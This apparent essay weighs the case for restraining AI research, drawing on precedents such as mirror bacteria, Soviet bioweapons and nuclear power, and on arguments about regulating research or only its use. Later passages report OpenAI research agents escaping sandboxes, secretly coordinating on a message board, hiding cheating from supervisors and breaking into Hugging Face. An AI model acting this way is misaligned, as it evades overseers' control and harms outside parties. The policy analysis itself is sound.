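Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight, for instance with particles released high in the atmosphere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such methods could act relatively quickly but might have a wide range of unintended consequences. No treaty forbids small outdoor experiments, but opposition from scientists, campaigners and local people has stopped several. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon. A Harvard team hoped to release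 a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it called off a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Universities complied with this informal veto more readily than entrepreneurs. In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico that carried sulphur dioxide, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. The veto had lasted a little over a decade when ARIA, a British government agency, agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor trials. The veto left researchers with little field data, though they kept modelling the effects on computers.

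### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, placing much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme at its height.

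The treaty did not provide for inspections. When anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect, and ordered an end to the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

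The convention helped to make these weapons disreputable, and no country openly has a programme today. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the state that most needed it, and American disarmament may have made a secret Soviet arsenal more valuable.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists recommended that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it (quoted in Bulletin of the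 Atomic Scientists, 2024). They wanted work on individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses, to continue.

Some of those calling for restraint gave up their own ambitions. Kate Adamala was trying to make mirror cells before she came to fear the consequences, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists built the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, also supports a halt, according to its *Risks of mirror bacteria*.

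Official bodies have since acted quickly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, and the American policy of July 2026 bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms. But there is no binding global ban, and much privately funded work falls outside the rules. Scientists also disagree about the stage at which research should stop, because the techniques that lead towards a mirror bacterium also yield useful drugs.

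It is too early to call the agreement on mirror life a success. In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up something they could soon build. Agreeing early still helps, because no company has built a business around mirror life and no laboratory has a nearly finished organism to defend.

### Is it easier to prevent an invention than its spread?

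Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies declined to pursue, argues from cases like these that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Invention takes a rare combination of capital, educated people, reliable law and the prospect of profit, which is why most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, the cluster typically doesn't re-form in another country. But once the technology exists, other countries have a design to copy and know that it works.

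Heninger's main example is nuclear power. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. In his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead tightened its rules until new plants were unprofitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Countries that kept building reactors still used designs from before 1970. He concludes that a long halt to AI could be similarly dull, and would not need the global police state that some critics of a pause expect.

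American utilities finished dozens of reactors after 1978, but approvals of new ones stopped for decades. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged utilities from building. France built most of its reactors after 1978, and China has built dozens since. Nuclear power shows that costly rules in a leading country can hold back an industry for a generation without a police state, and Heninger may be right that they slowed improvement elsewhere. But regulators were restricting construction long after the reactor was invented, so the case doesn't show that a government can stop an invention before it exists.

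Nuclear weapons fit his argument better in one respect. About ten countries have them, and by his count only the United States and France developed them independently, which suggests that copying is much easier than inventing. But many more countries could have built the bomb and have not. Governments have limited its spread fairly well, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. He Jiankui's demonstration did not lead to widespread copying either, even though CRISPR is cheap and widely available. So preventing an invention isn't always easier than limiting its spread, and how much easier it is depends on what an imitator needs.

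A ban on inventing a technology can be more likely to hold than a later ban on copying it, because fewer groups have to obey. Suppose three groups could make the invention, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of obeying a ban for ten years. The chance that all three obey is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If fifty groups could copy the invention once it exists, the chance that all fifty obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The early ban would have no advantage if fifty groups could have made the invention themselves.

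RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) uses the same reasoning to reject the usual practice of letting a technology develop and then managing the harm. Once one viable mirror organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce it could spread too quickly to contain.

AI capabilities spread fast. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. As Heninger's argument predicts, halting American research would slow Chinese companies too if they caught up mainly by copying American methods, but they would carry on if they caught up mainly through their own inventions. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because both sides were working at full speed during that period.

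Trying to contain a dangerous system after it exists would probably be a poor plan. A trained model is a file, and people can copy it far more easily than they can make plutonium, although they still need chips to run it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

Heninger accepts that AI differs from his other examples because researchers can work remotely and send the result anywhere, but he replies that a government can enforce its law where researchers live as well as where they work. He also expects that a long pause would drive money and talent out of the field and so slow algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. That would help keep the yearly chance of a singularity from rising under a ban, but only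 if the ban covered most of the places where the money and talent could go.

### The conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

The cases differ in how many groups could do the work, how much anyone stood to gain from it, how easily outsiders could detect violations, and whether the scientists agreed to stop. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Case | Few capable groups | Weak demand | Breach easy to see | Scientists' consent | Result |
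|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, at that stage | Partly | Mostly | Held for seven months |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | Partly | Divided | Funding stopped for three years |
| Human cloning | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has held since 1997 |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No, and growing | Yes, after a birth | Mostly | One known breach |
| Outdoor geoengineering | No, for small trials | Until recently | Partly | Divided | Held for about a decade, now weakening |
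| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No, for military reasons | No | No | Secret breach for 17 years |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Untested |
| Frontier AI research | Yes, for now | No | Partly | Divided | |

The small number of capable groups is the factor that most favors restraining AI research. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and Heninger notes that several stages of their supply chain also depend on one or a few firms. Regulators would therefore have few organizations to oversee, though cheaper methods would increase the number.

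In terms of demand, AI resembles the successful cases less than any other example does, except the Soviet one. The companies that would have to stop are already selling the systems that speed up research. Heninger replies that policymakers hear extravagant promises about many technologies and can't know that those about AI will come true. That reply has been weaker since AI companies began to measure large gains inside their own laboratories. Governments also want AI for military reasons, and the Soviet programme shows that a state may break a promise to get a weapon with no commercial market.

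Some breaches come to light because the person responsible wants the credit. He Jiankui announced his experiment himself, and the bird flu researchers published theirs. But a company that uses a model internally to build a better one can profit from the result while keeping the method secret. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot tell which experiments are running in them. Inspectors might be able to find out more, but the Soviet case gives a reason for caution, since a programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for more than a decade.

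Some leading AI researchers want a slowdown, and others reject it. By contrast, the scientists who first raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and mirror life included people who would have done the forbidden work, which Berg thought was why the public believed them. Academic biologists also had more freedom to stop, because they largely chose their own experiments. An AI researcher who declines to run an experiment at a company can usually expect the employer to give it to someone else, or to an AI agent.

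AI research also differs from these cases in how it is funded. The American government stopped gain-of-function experiments by withholding grants, without passing a law, and it has now done the same for mirror organisms. Frontier AI companies rely mainly on private capital, so a government that wants to hold back their research has to regulate it openly and defend the rule against firms with a lot to lose.

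### How far a handful of cases can be trusted

People remember these episodes partly because restraint was unusual. Heninger himself says that most technologies face no ban or stifling regulation. How feasible restraint looks also depends on which cases are chosen. In 1939, a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, to keep the results from Germany, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Restraint would look hopeless in a list of such failures and easy in a list that left out the Soviet programme, and neither list could provide a success rate to apply to AI.

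The cases also cannot show which condition matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The conditions tend to occur together, since a technology that few people want usually has few people working on it. If few groups are capable of developing AI but demand for it is strong, only the Soviet case matches that combination, and it involved a state hiding its own work rather than a government regulating private firms.

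Secrecy and time make the record even less certain. In 1988 a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because the programme that violated it was still hidden, and a list made today might be wrong for the same reason. Heninger puts the longest pauses for which there is much evidence at about 50 years. Pauses that long would matter to anyone hoping to delay a singularity, but we can infer very little from them about whether one could be prevented permanently.

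## What is the case against regulating research directly?

Even if a government could hold back AI research for decades, it might be a mistake to try. Some people who hold this view still take the idea of a singularity seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, yet he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that a democratic government should react to what its people want. Most such sceptics accept regulation of how AI is used and object only to controls on research.

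### Can officials tell which research is dangerous?

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2022) argued that regulators could not tell which lines of research threaten humanity's existence, so their rules would hold back AI as a whole. He argued that such research was even harder to identify because the threats were neither imminent nor probable.

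Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates the difficulty. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017, partly to make AI safer, because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one in each pair. A second model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

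1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

An answer that scores two points higher than its rival should therefore win about 88 percent of the time. Finally, the developer trains the original model, by trial and error, to produce high-scoring answers.

Companies train models on people's choices between answers to make them refuse dangerous requests, but this method also makes models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of an ordinary model with 175 billion. A very similar procedure, which replaces the human choices with an automatic check on whether a computer program works, makes models better at programming, and so at AI research. A regulator in 2017 would therefore have had to either block a safety technique by banning the method or allow a large advance in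 capability by exempting it as safety research.

Even an expert regulator would stop many harmless projects if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and the regulator stops 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would then stop 9 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, so 11 of every 12 stopped projects would be harmless.

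A law can avoid much of this problem by covering only projects with some visible feature, such as a very large training run or the use of AI agents to design the next model. If 8 of the 10 dangerous projects were among the 20 largest, and the law covered only those 20, the same regulator would stop about seven dangerous projects and one harmless one. The law would not cover the other two dangerous projects. McGinnis's point about imminence has also become weaker since 2022, because leading companies now report that AI does much of their research.

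Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument about ignorance by drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people, some of whom discover what they want only when they have to choose. Dickinson points out that after at least a century of interest, scientists still can't say whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, and he doubts that legislators will do better with generative AI. He would rather leave new technologies to old, general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, which courts can adapt case by case.

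Hayek's argument is strong where the law has to balance many people's preferences, as in Dickinson's example of a ban on deepfakes that might also suppress good political parody. But people can learn from trial and error only if they survive their errors, and an intelligence explosion that went wrong might leave no chance to try again. A reply to the general argument from uncertainty in Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that regulators have often had to act on risks nobody could quantify exactly. Winter and Bullock concede in *Radical Optionality* that regulating AI well will be unusually difficult, even compared with regulating earlier technologies. That difficulty is a good reason to keep detailed instructions for researchers out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all, because doing nothing also relies on a guess about the danger.

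### Should rules wait until somebody uses the technology?

Writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed that governments leave AI research alone and regulate its applications in fields such as transport, medicine and politics. He thought regulation was too blunt and slow for a fast-moving science.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made the same distinction in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology that becomes an application only when someone puts it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were held responsible for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The analogy is persuasive because the user usually knows things that the maker can't. The same model can find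 a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital or for a blackmailer, and its training doesn't determine which.

An article in Fortune (2026) applied this reasoning to people. Everyone is capable of committing a crime, but the law punishes the act instead of imprisoning everybody as a precaution. Arkoudas similarly argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that regulating AI as a whole makes as little sense as regulating all software.

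Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. The following year he compared demanding rules for superintelligence to demanding rules in 1925 for jets that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. Nobody could have written sensible rules then because nobody knew how such aircraft would work. He doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and according to New Humanist he has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below that of an asteroid strike.

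Ng has not softened his position as AI has improved. In a letter in the spring of 2026, he called for limits on applications that harm people, whether or not they use AI. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV in September that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science". A month later, in New Delhi, he described the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as a set of engineering problems. *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) records his comparison with aviation, where engineers have made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He added that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and that the law should likewise hold the people who direct an AI system responsible.

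Both aviation analogies are flawed because aircraft makers do not fix faults under use-based rules alone. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. Even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before a test flight, because it could fall on people who had no part in the experiment. LeCun is right that officials could not have written those rules in 1925, but they did regulate each new jet before it carried paying passengers.

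Research on AI can now hurt bystanders too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and no customer was using them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also just announced serious failures to contain their agents.

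A defender of use-based regulation can answer that breaking into computers is already illegal, and that running agents in a test counts as using them. On this view, companies would be liable for the accident, and fear of liability would make them careful. However, no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs an experiment with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion. Liability therefore gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have, and that fraction shrinks as the possible damage grows.

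### Does freedom of inquiry protect AI research?

Many people believe that scientists should be free to study and publish without asking permission. In the United States, the First Amendment gives this belief legal force by forbidding the government to abridge freedom of speech. AI developers most often cite *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about encryption.

In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software as a kind of munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code (instructions in a language that programmers read and write) for an encryption program called Snuffle, along with a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that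 the code was speech, as was the paper. The licensing rule was therefore a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens, and American courts nearly always strike those down. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* calls one of the district court's rulings the leading case on encryption and free speech.

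In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. But it excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes. The court then withdrew this opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government let Bernstein publish before they could rule. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but binds no other court.

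The precedent would protect AI researchers most when they publish. Mark and Scher examined a scheme that would let the government classify AI research as it does nuclear weapons research. They concluded that courts would treat the scheme as a prior restraint, which the government can defend only by proving that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a court did stop a magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for silencing anyone because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence.

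Training a model is a different activity from publishing a paper about it. The government tried to stop Bernstein from sharing Snuffle, not from running it on his own computer. Similarly, a chemist may publish the recipe for an explosive reaction without having a right to carry it out in a block of flats. On this reading, a limit on large training runs restricts what companies do with machines, so *Bernstein* offers little protection against it.

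Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions to a machine, and that even an expert would learn nothing from reading them. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) replies that a digital photograph is also unreadable until a computer decodes it. He sees a language model as a compilation of other people's speech, shaped by developers who decide what to include, and the Supreme Court has protected editorial choices of that kind. If he is right, a law limiting the size or development of language models would have to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling public interest and go no further than that interest requires.

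Regulation could pass even strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist organisations, without proof that any attack was imminent. They also think a licensing system for models could survive if it had clear standards and quick decisions, let developers appeal to a court, and made the government justify each refusal.

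Recent lawsuits suggest that the strength of a First Amendment challenge to an AI rule depends largely on whether the rule concerns what a model expresses. In March 2026 a federal judge found that California could probably require developers to publish summaries of their training data, since this merely informs customers about a product (Reason, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The following month xAI, which had brought that case, sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by algorithms, arguing that the law would force it to train its model to adopt the state's opinions (Cahill, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). That argument would be much harder to make against a rule that limited how much compute a company used, or how much of the work its agents did unsupervised.

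### Would restrictions cost knowledge about safety?

Instead of regulation, McGinnis wants governments to subsidise the development of AI that poses no existential threat, because this would build knowledge of the dangers. The think tank ITIF (2026) likewise argues that safety research should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. This supports both arguments to some extent, because nobody could have studied that behaviour in a real system until agents were capable of it.

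However, this argument supports studying the most capable existing models, which would remain available under a rule that restricts only the next generation. Rapid development can also make safety research less useful. If a thorough study of a model takes two years and companies produce a new generation every six months, researchers will always be reporting on systems that are four generations old. A long halt would bring diminishing returns, since later systems may fail in ways that earlier ones never do. But a modest delay could let developers learn more about each generation before they build the next. OpenAI, for example, used its pause after the break-in to strengthen its monitoring.

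Subsidies have problems too. In the earlier game where building is safe, each side gains one point by building, whatever its rival does. A government could offset this temptation by paying every capable company slightly more than one point not to build, but taxpayers would have to keep paying for as long as it lasted. A smaller subsidy would produce more safety research without stopping anyone's dangerous research. Officials would also have to decide which projects were safe enough to fund, so McGinnis's doubts about regulators' knowledge apply to his own remedy. His best defence is that a mistaken subsidy does less harm than a mistaken ban, because it usually just wastes money instead of stopping valuable work.

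### Would rules entrench the largest companies?

Ng told a forum at the US Senate in 2023 that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He said in New Delhi that a company that has spent billions training a model is seriously threatened by anyone who publishes a comparable model for free, and that a safety law could remove that threat. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*, the investor Steve Eisman also thinks AI companies are manufacturing a crisis in the hope of regulation, because they know that nothing protects them from competition.

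Economists call the general phenomenon regulatory capture. Dickinson quotes its best-known theorist, George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and brings three companies $100 million each. The companies have good reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, but a dollar a year is too little to make opposing it worth a citizen's time. Dickinson thinks AI makes capture easier because officials need technical knowledge that they can get mainly from the companies they regulate. Compliance also takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. A safety program that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent at one that earns $50 million.

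The facts only partly support the accusation about motives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who run two of the largest companies in the industry, both oppose a broad slowdown. Constantin's outlet looked into the wave of warnings in September 2026 and found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating a campaign. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motive shows very little about the danger.

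The concern about competition is more serious, but it depends on what the rule restricts. A ban on publishing powerful models would most hurt competitors that give their models away, as Ng fears. A limit on using AI to develop more AI would mainly restrict the few companies at the frontier. Legislators can also exempt small firms from the paperwork. LawAI argues that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were very light laws of this type, which required companies to publish a safety plan and act reasonably but let them choose the precautions. Such laws address the complaint about burdens better than the complaint about capture, because large companies would also lobby for a law that lets them write their own safety plans.

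Rules on research can also concentrate power in governments. An agency that licensed every large training run could reward the president's friends or demand that companies share their most powerful systems. The safeguards that Mark and Scher recommend, especially clear standards and appeals to a court, would reduce this danger but not remove it. But power may concentrate without regulation too. Despite his scepticism, Ball worries about the influence of AI companies that might be worth $50 trillion.

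### What would a delay cost?

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, responded the same day that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said these benefits were already tangible, while many of the dire risks remained speculative. He added that China would continue developing AI regardless of a US ban.

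The possible losses from delaying advanced AI are large. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about 600,000 more deaths. If it also raised economic growth by one percentage point a year, the same delay would leave incomes about 1 percent lower than they would have been in every later year while the faster growth lasted. These losses are easy to overlook because people harmed by a medicine's delay never learn that they could have had it sooner.

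Whether these deaths outweigh the benefits of delay depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. With 8 billion people alive, 600,000 deaths are equivalent to a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk by more than that. In his statement to the Senate forum, Ng put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century at about 1 in 10 million. That is equivalent to 800 deaths, so by his estimate a year's delay could not be worthwhile. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within a decade, which is equivalent to at least 800 million deaths. By his estimate, the delay would be justified if it removed even a thousandth of the danger. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution. Much of the disagreement over regulating research comes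 from this roughly millionfold difference in estimates, which economic studies of the benefits of AI can't resolve.

Castro's contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks helps his case less than it first appears to. The tangible benefits come from systems that already exist, and a rule about future research need not take those benefits away. Such a rule would postpone the benefits of systems that nobody has built, and those benefits are speculative too. Many of them would also have to wait for clinical trials and other slow steps that AI research can't shorten.

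Still, his criticism carries weight against this particular bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some systems already on sale might fit that description, and a court that read it literally could deprive people of benefits they have now.

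### Goertzel and Pitt's prediction

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt raised a more practical objection, that governments would never adopt a ban. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AI was within reach.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that before a breakthrough in AGI, a ban would fail because ordinary AI was too valuable and nobody could separate it from the research that led to AGI. A government would have to decide how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot could be before it became illegal. They mentioned a workshop where about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. After the breakthrough, they argued, AGI would be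 too obviously valuable to give up. Some countries would continue the research while others negotiated, and a ban that many countries broke could leave the work to the least responsible. The one exception they allowed was that if progress stalled soon after the breakthrough, diplomats might have time to negotiate something like the treaties on nuclear weapons.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a reasonable candidate for the Sputnik moment, and no major government had banned AGI research by then. The years since have also gone largely as they predicted. At the start of September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI regulators, according to Forkast, which also reported that the Sanders and Casar bill had no number or committee yet. Less than two weeks later, Trump rejected a slowdown (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called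 for it*).

But Goertzel and Pitt did not foresee that the heads of AI companies would ask for restraint. They expected businesses and armed forces that relied on AI to oppose a ban. Trump was responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who two days earlier had asked the industry to slow down. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* recounts that Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Goertzel and Pitt also assumed that the risks would stay speculative, but Sanders could point to the attack on Hugging Face when he announced his bill.

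They were also predicting what would happen to bans, and governments have milder options. The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable models, and Constantin points out that its list of risks includes loss of control and models that copy themselves. In the United States, Trump has set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted a broader safety bill. The forecast has held up well so far for outright bans, but it is a poor guide to whether governments will adopt narrower rules.

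### Which objections apply to a narrow rule?

Amodei has proposed a rule much narrower than a ban. It would require a company to wait before using a newly trained model to develop its successors. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the rule as a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself. The table sorts the objections by whether they would apply to a rule this limited.

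| Objection | Counts against | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can't identify dangerous research | Mainly broad rules | A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to judge ideas |
| Harm comes from use | Any research rule | The objection is to the stage at which the law steps in |
| Inquiry and publication deserve protection | Any rule on publishing, but few rules on training | A waiting period leaves researchers free to publish |
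| Safety knowledge comes from capable systems | Mainly broad rules | Researchers can study the new model while they wait |
| Rules entrench large companies | Any research rule, to some degree | A narrow rule gives officials less discretion, but companies will still lobby over it |
| Delay costs lives and growth | Mainly broad rules | Customers can use the new model during the wait |
| Governments will not act | Mainly bans | A country that adopts a short wait gives up less to its rivals |

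The objection that research would move abroad or continue in secret also applies to any rule on research, although it is weaker when the rule places little burden on researchers.

Only the use-based position rejects research rules on principle, so people who hold it should oppose even a 14-day wait. Their case is strongest if experiments inside a company can't seriously harm anyone outside it, which became harder to believe after the events of summer 2026. But someone who worries mainly about ignorant officials or lost medicines could support Amodei's rule without contradicting themselves.

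The objection that regulation would delay progress is the hardest to assess, because a rule that looks narrow on paper may have broad effects. If self-improving AI systems turned out to be the source of most future medical and economic progress, even a short wait before each new generation would postpone nearly all of it. But in that case the research would also advance very fast, and mistakes in it would be more dangerous.

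## Why do others hold that rules on use come too late?

Supporters of controlling AI research object mainly to the timing of rules on use. They argue that by the time anyone uses a finished system, the worst harm may already have happened, or the steps that led to it may be irreversible.

### An explosion would start inside a company

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from recursive self-improvement, which can happen without customers. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's authors.

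Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies software quality by 2^r, and the automated workforce grows in proportion. Each doubling of research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is 1.2, each takes 13 percent less time, and if r is 1.9, 46 percent less.

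Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from past AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about 18 months. If a legislature then took a year to respond to an alarming product, AI would advance in that year as much as it would in ten years at today's speed. They conclude that governments must prepare their measures in advance.

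Other obstacles could well prevent an intelligence explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, and experiments need compute. If those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that greater efficiency alone would eventually hit the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes, so AI must also master new kinds of task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), allows that self-improvement might only multiply the speed of progress, or might peter out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided over the idea of an intelligence explosion and that many reject it altogether.

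The argument about timing still holds if the loop is weaker, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal systems don't get the user complaints, press coverage and tests by independent researchers that products on sale do. Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's own code. One federal bill they studied counted a system as deployed only once it left the developer's custody, so its ban on unsafe deployment could not apply to a system the company kept for itself.

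Companies may have growing reasons to keep their best systems private. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect automated research to help the leading company extend its lead, which makes the best system more valuable as a private tool than as a product. A rule that made release expensive would strengthen this incentive.

Legislatures could define use to include a company's internal use of its own models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. European law is less clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds two ways the act might apply to internal models, but the act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. Better drafting could close such gaps, but anyone who accepted a limit on using one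 model to build the next would be giving up the exemption for research.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 is the best evidence that harm can come before release. It began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to sell. The company ran many of the models' agents in virtual computers with no internet access and no way to contact one another. One agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking the others for a missing file. Within two weeks, another agent had found a way onto the internet.

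According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the managers handling a security problem in early July did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

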